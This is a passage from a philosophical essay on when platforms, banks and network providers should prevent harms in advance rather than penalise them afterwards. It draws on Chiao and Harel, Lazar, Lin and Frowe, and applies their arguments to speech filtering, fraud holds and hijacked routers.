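Chiao and Harel begin with a thought experiment. A man is about to assault someone, and you can press a button that painlessly makes him lose interest. It seems obvious that you should press it. It seems less obvious if the button would prevent every assault. Canadian law defines assault to include any intentional touching without consent, so the button would also stop people from giving a friend an unexpected hug.

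A filter that blocks a whole category of posts is like the second button. Four considerations help decide whether to block speech in advance or respond to it afterwards.

- **Fit.** Prevention works best when a precise rule picks out only what is harmful. Whether a remark is harassment often depends on its context, which someone can judge better afterwards.
- **Cost of errors.** Missing a post that urges someone to kill himself may be disastrous. Wrongly blocking criticism of a government may be worse than letting some falsehoods through.
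- **Transparency.** A filter usually works out of sight, while people can watch and criticise a public decision about a particular post.
- **Changing norms.** People sometimes break a rule and thereby show that it is wrong. Perfect prevention would have stopped Rosa Parks from keeping her seat on the bus.

In 2016 Facebook removed the famous photograph showing Kim Phuc as a naked child fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam, then restored it after an outcry. If a filter had silently blocked every copy, far fewer people might have noticed that its nudity rule needed an exception.

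Lazar extends the worry by imagining Pre-Emptopolis, where software makes it impossible to break any rule. Ordinary law has to be public because people can't follow rules they don't know, but the rulers of Pre-Emptopolis needn't announce theirs. Under ordinary law, people can also protest a bad law by openly disobeying it and persuading others to join them, which nobody in Pre-Emptopolis can do.

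Chiao and Harel conclude that prevention suits narrowly defined, very harmful acts that almost everyone agrees are wrong, such as sharing images of child abuse. The volume of posts is another reason for prevention, since no platform can hold a hearing about each one.

They apply the four considerations mainly to speech, but these are also useful for networks and payments. Filtering a flood of hostile traffic is an ideal case for prevention, because the traffic is easy to recognise and society learns nothing from letting it through. In the payment case, everyone agrees that theft is wrong, but the pattern of transfers is weak evidence of guilt. This again favours holding the payment briefly and leaving any penalty until the bank knows more.

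The journalist's suspension is harder to classify because it both penalises her for one post and prevents all her later ones, which nobody has objected to. Prevention is meant to apply to a defined kind of act, so it can't justify silencing her on every subject. Distinguishing penalties from prevention helps a platform decide when to act, but the limit on how severely it acts still has to come from the policing model.

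### Public health

Health authorities may isolate a traveller with a dangerous infection even if she did nothing wrong. Lin considers a similar argument for acting against hijacked computers. A botnet spreads like a disease, often without the owners' knowledge, so defenders might isolate infected machines or send them a security patch. Doing so would protect the public as well as the current victim. The argument could also justify action against every infected machine, even those not yet attacking anyone.

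Lin suggests that owners may be partly to blame, since malware is a well-known risk, though he recognizes that this comes close to blaming victims. Isolation can be justified without blaming owners, because it depends on the danger a machine poses. The household's internet provider could therefore restrict their router without accusing them of anything. Like a decent health service with a patient in quarantine, it would then owe them an explanation, help with the repair and an end to the restriction as soon as the danger has passed.

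This account fits the router case better than the policing model does, because it doesn't treat the family as suspects. It supports isolation more strongly than forced treatment, though, because a provider can lift a limit on the router's traffic within minutes, while a stranger who installs a patch without the family's consent may break the router. Lin notes that such powers normally belong to health authorities. He again suggests that they might pass to private defenders if no public body will act, but a provider that already serves the household has a much better claim to them than the service under attack.

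The model works badly for people who can explain themselves. A payee, unlike a router sending traffic, can explain why three strangers sent him money. If he is a mule who was deceived, he may need protection more than blame, and the bank could reasonably stop his transfers and tell him how the fraud works. An accomplice needs different treatment, and the bank can't tell which he is by treating both as infected. In the post case, comparing propaganda to a virus would encourage the platform to isolate anyone who had come into contact with it. The comparison leaves out people's reasons for sharing, and the journalist shared the clip to criticise it.

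Lin observes that action against a whole class goes further than self-defence allows. Such action is tolerable against machines when each one shows signs of infection and the restriction is mild. Allowing it against people would let a bank restrict everyone connected with a fraud ring because some of them might join in later.

### Force short of war

In 2013, Daniel Brunstetter and Megan Braun developed a suggestion by Michael Walzer into a proposed standard for force that falls between policing and war, such as a no-fly zone or a single missile strike. Limited force can be easier to justify than war because it usually costs less, has more predictable results and endangers fewer civilians. But they also require a reasonable expectation that it will not escalate into war.

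Helen Frowe replied that this separate standard is redundant, because the usual tests of necessity and proportionality already permit less harm when the threat is smaller. She seems right about enforcement software. A bank that already asks whether a hold would be enough, and whether the harm is worth it, gains little from classifying a freeze as "short of war". A bank that saw its role as halfway between police officer and soldier might also be tempted to stop treating customers as people with a right to an explanation.

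Lin's version of the idea is more modest. He compares cyberspace to a jostling crowd, where someone who gets bumped may push back but may not throw a punch. The analogy supports a small response to a small intrusion, but not in the case of the hijacked router, where pushing back would hit the family instead of the attacker.

The escalation requirement fits network defence, where a strike on a gang may bring reprisals against other people. It barely applies to the journalist or the payee, who are unlikely to start a wider conflict.

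Limited force can also add up to serious harm even if each act seems acceptable on its own. A government can order a missile strike far more easily than an invasion, so it may order many. Software makes repetition even easier. Disabling one router for a day might seem minor, but a service that does it to 50,000 households will probably cut off some people who are waiting for a doctor to call. Permission for limited force should therefore cap the total harm as well as the harm from each act.
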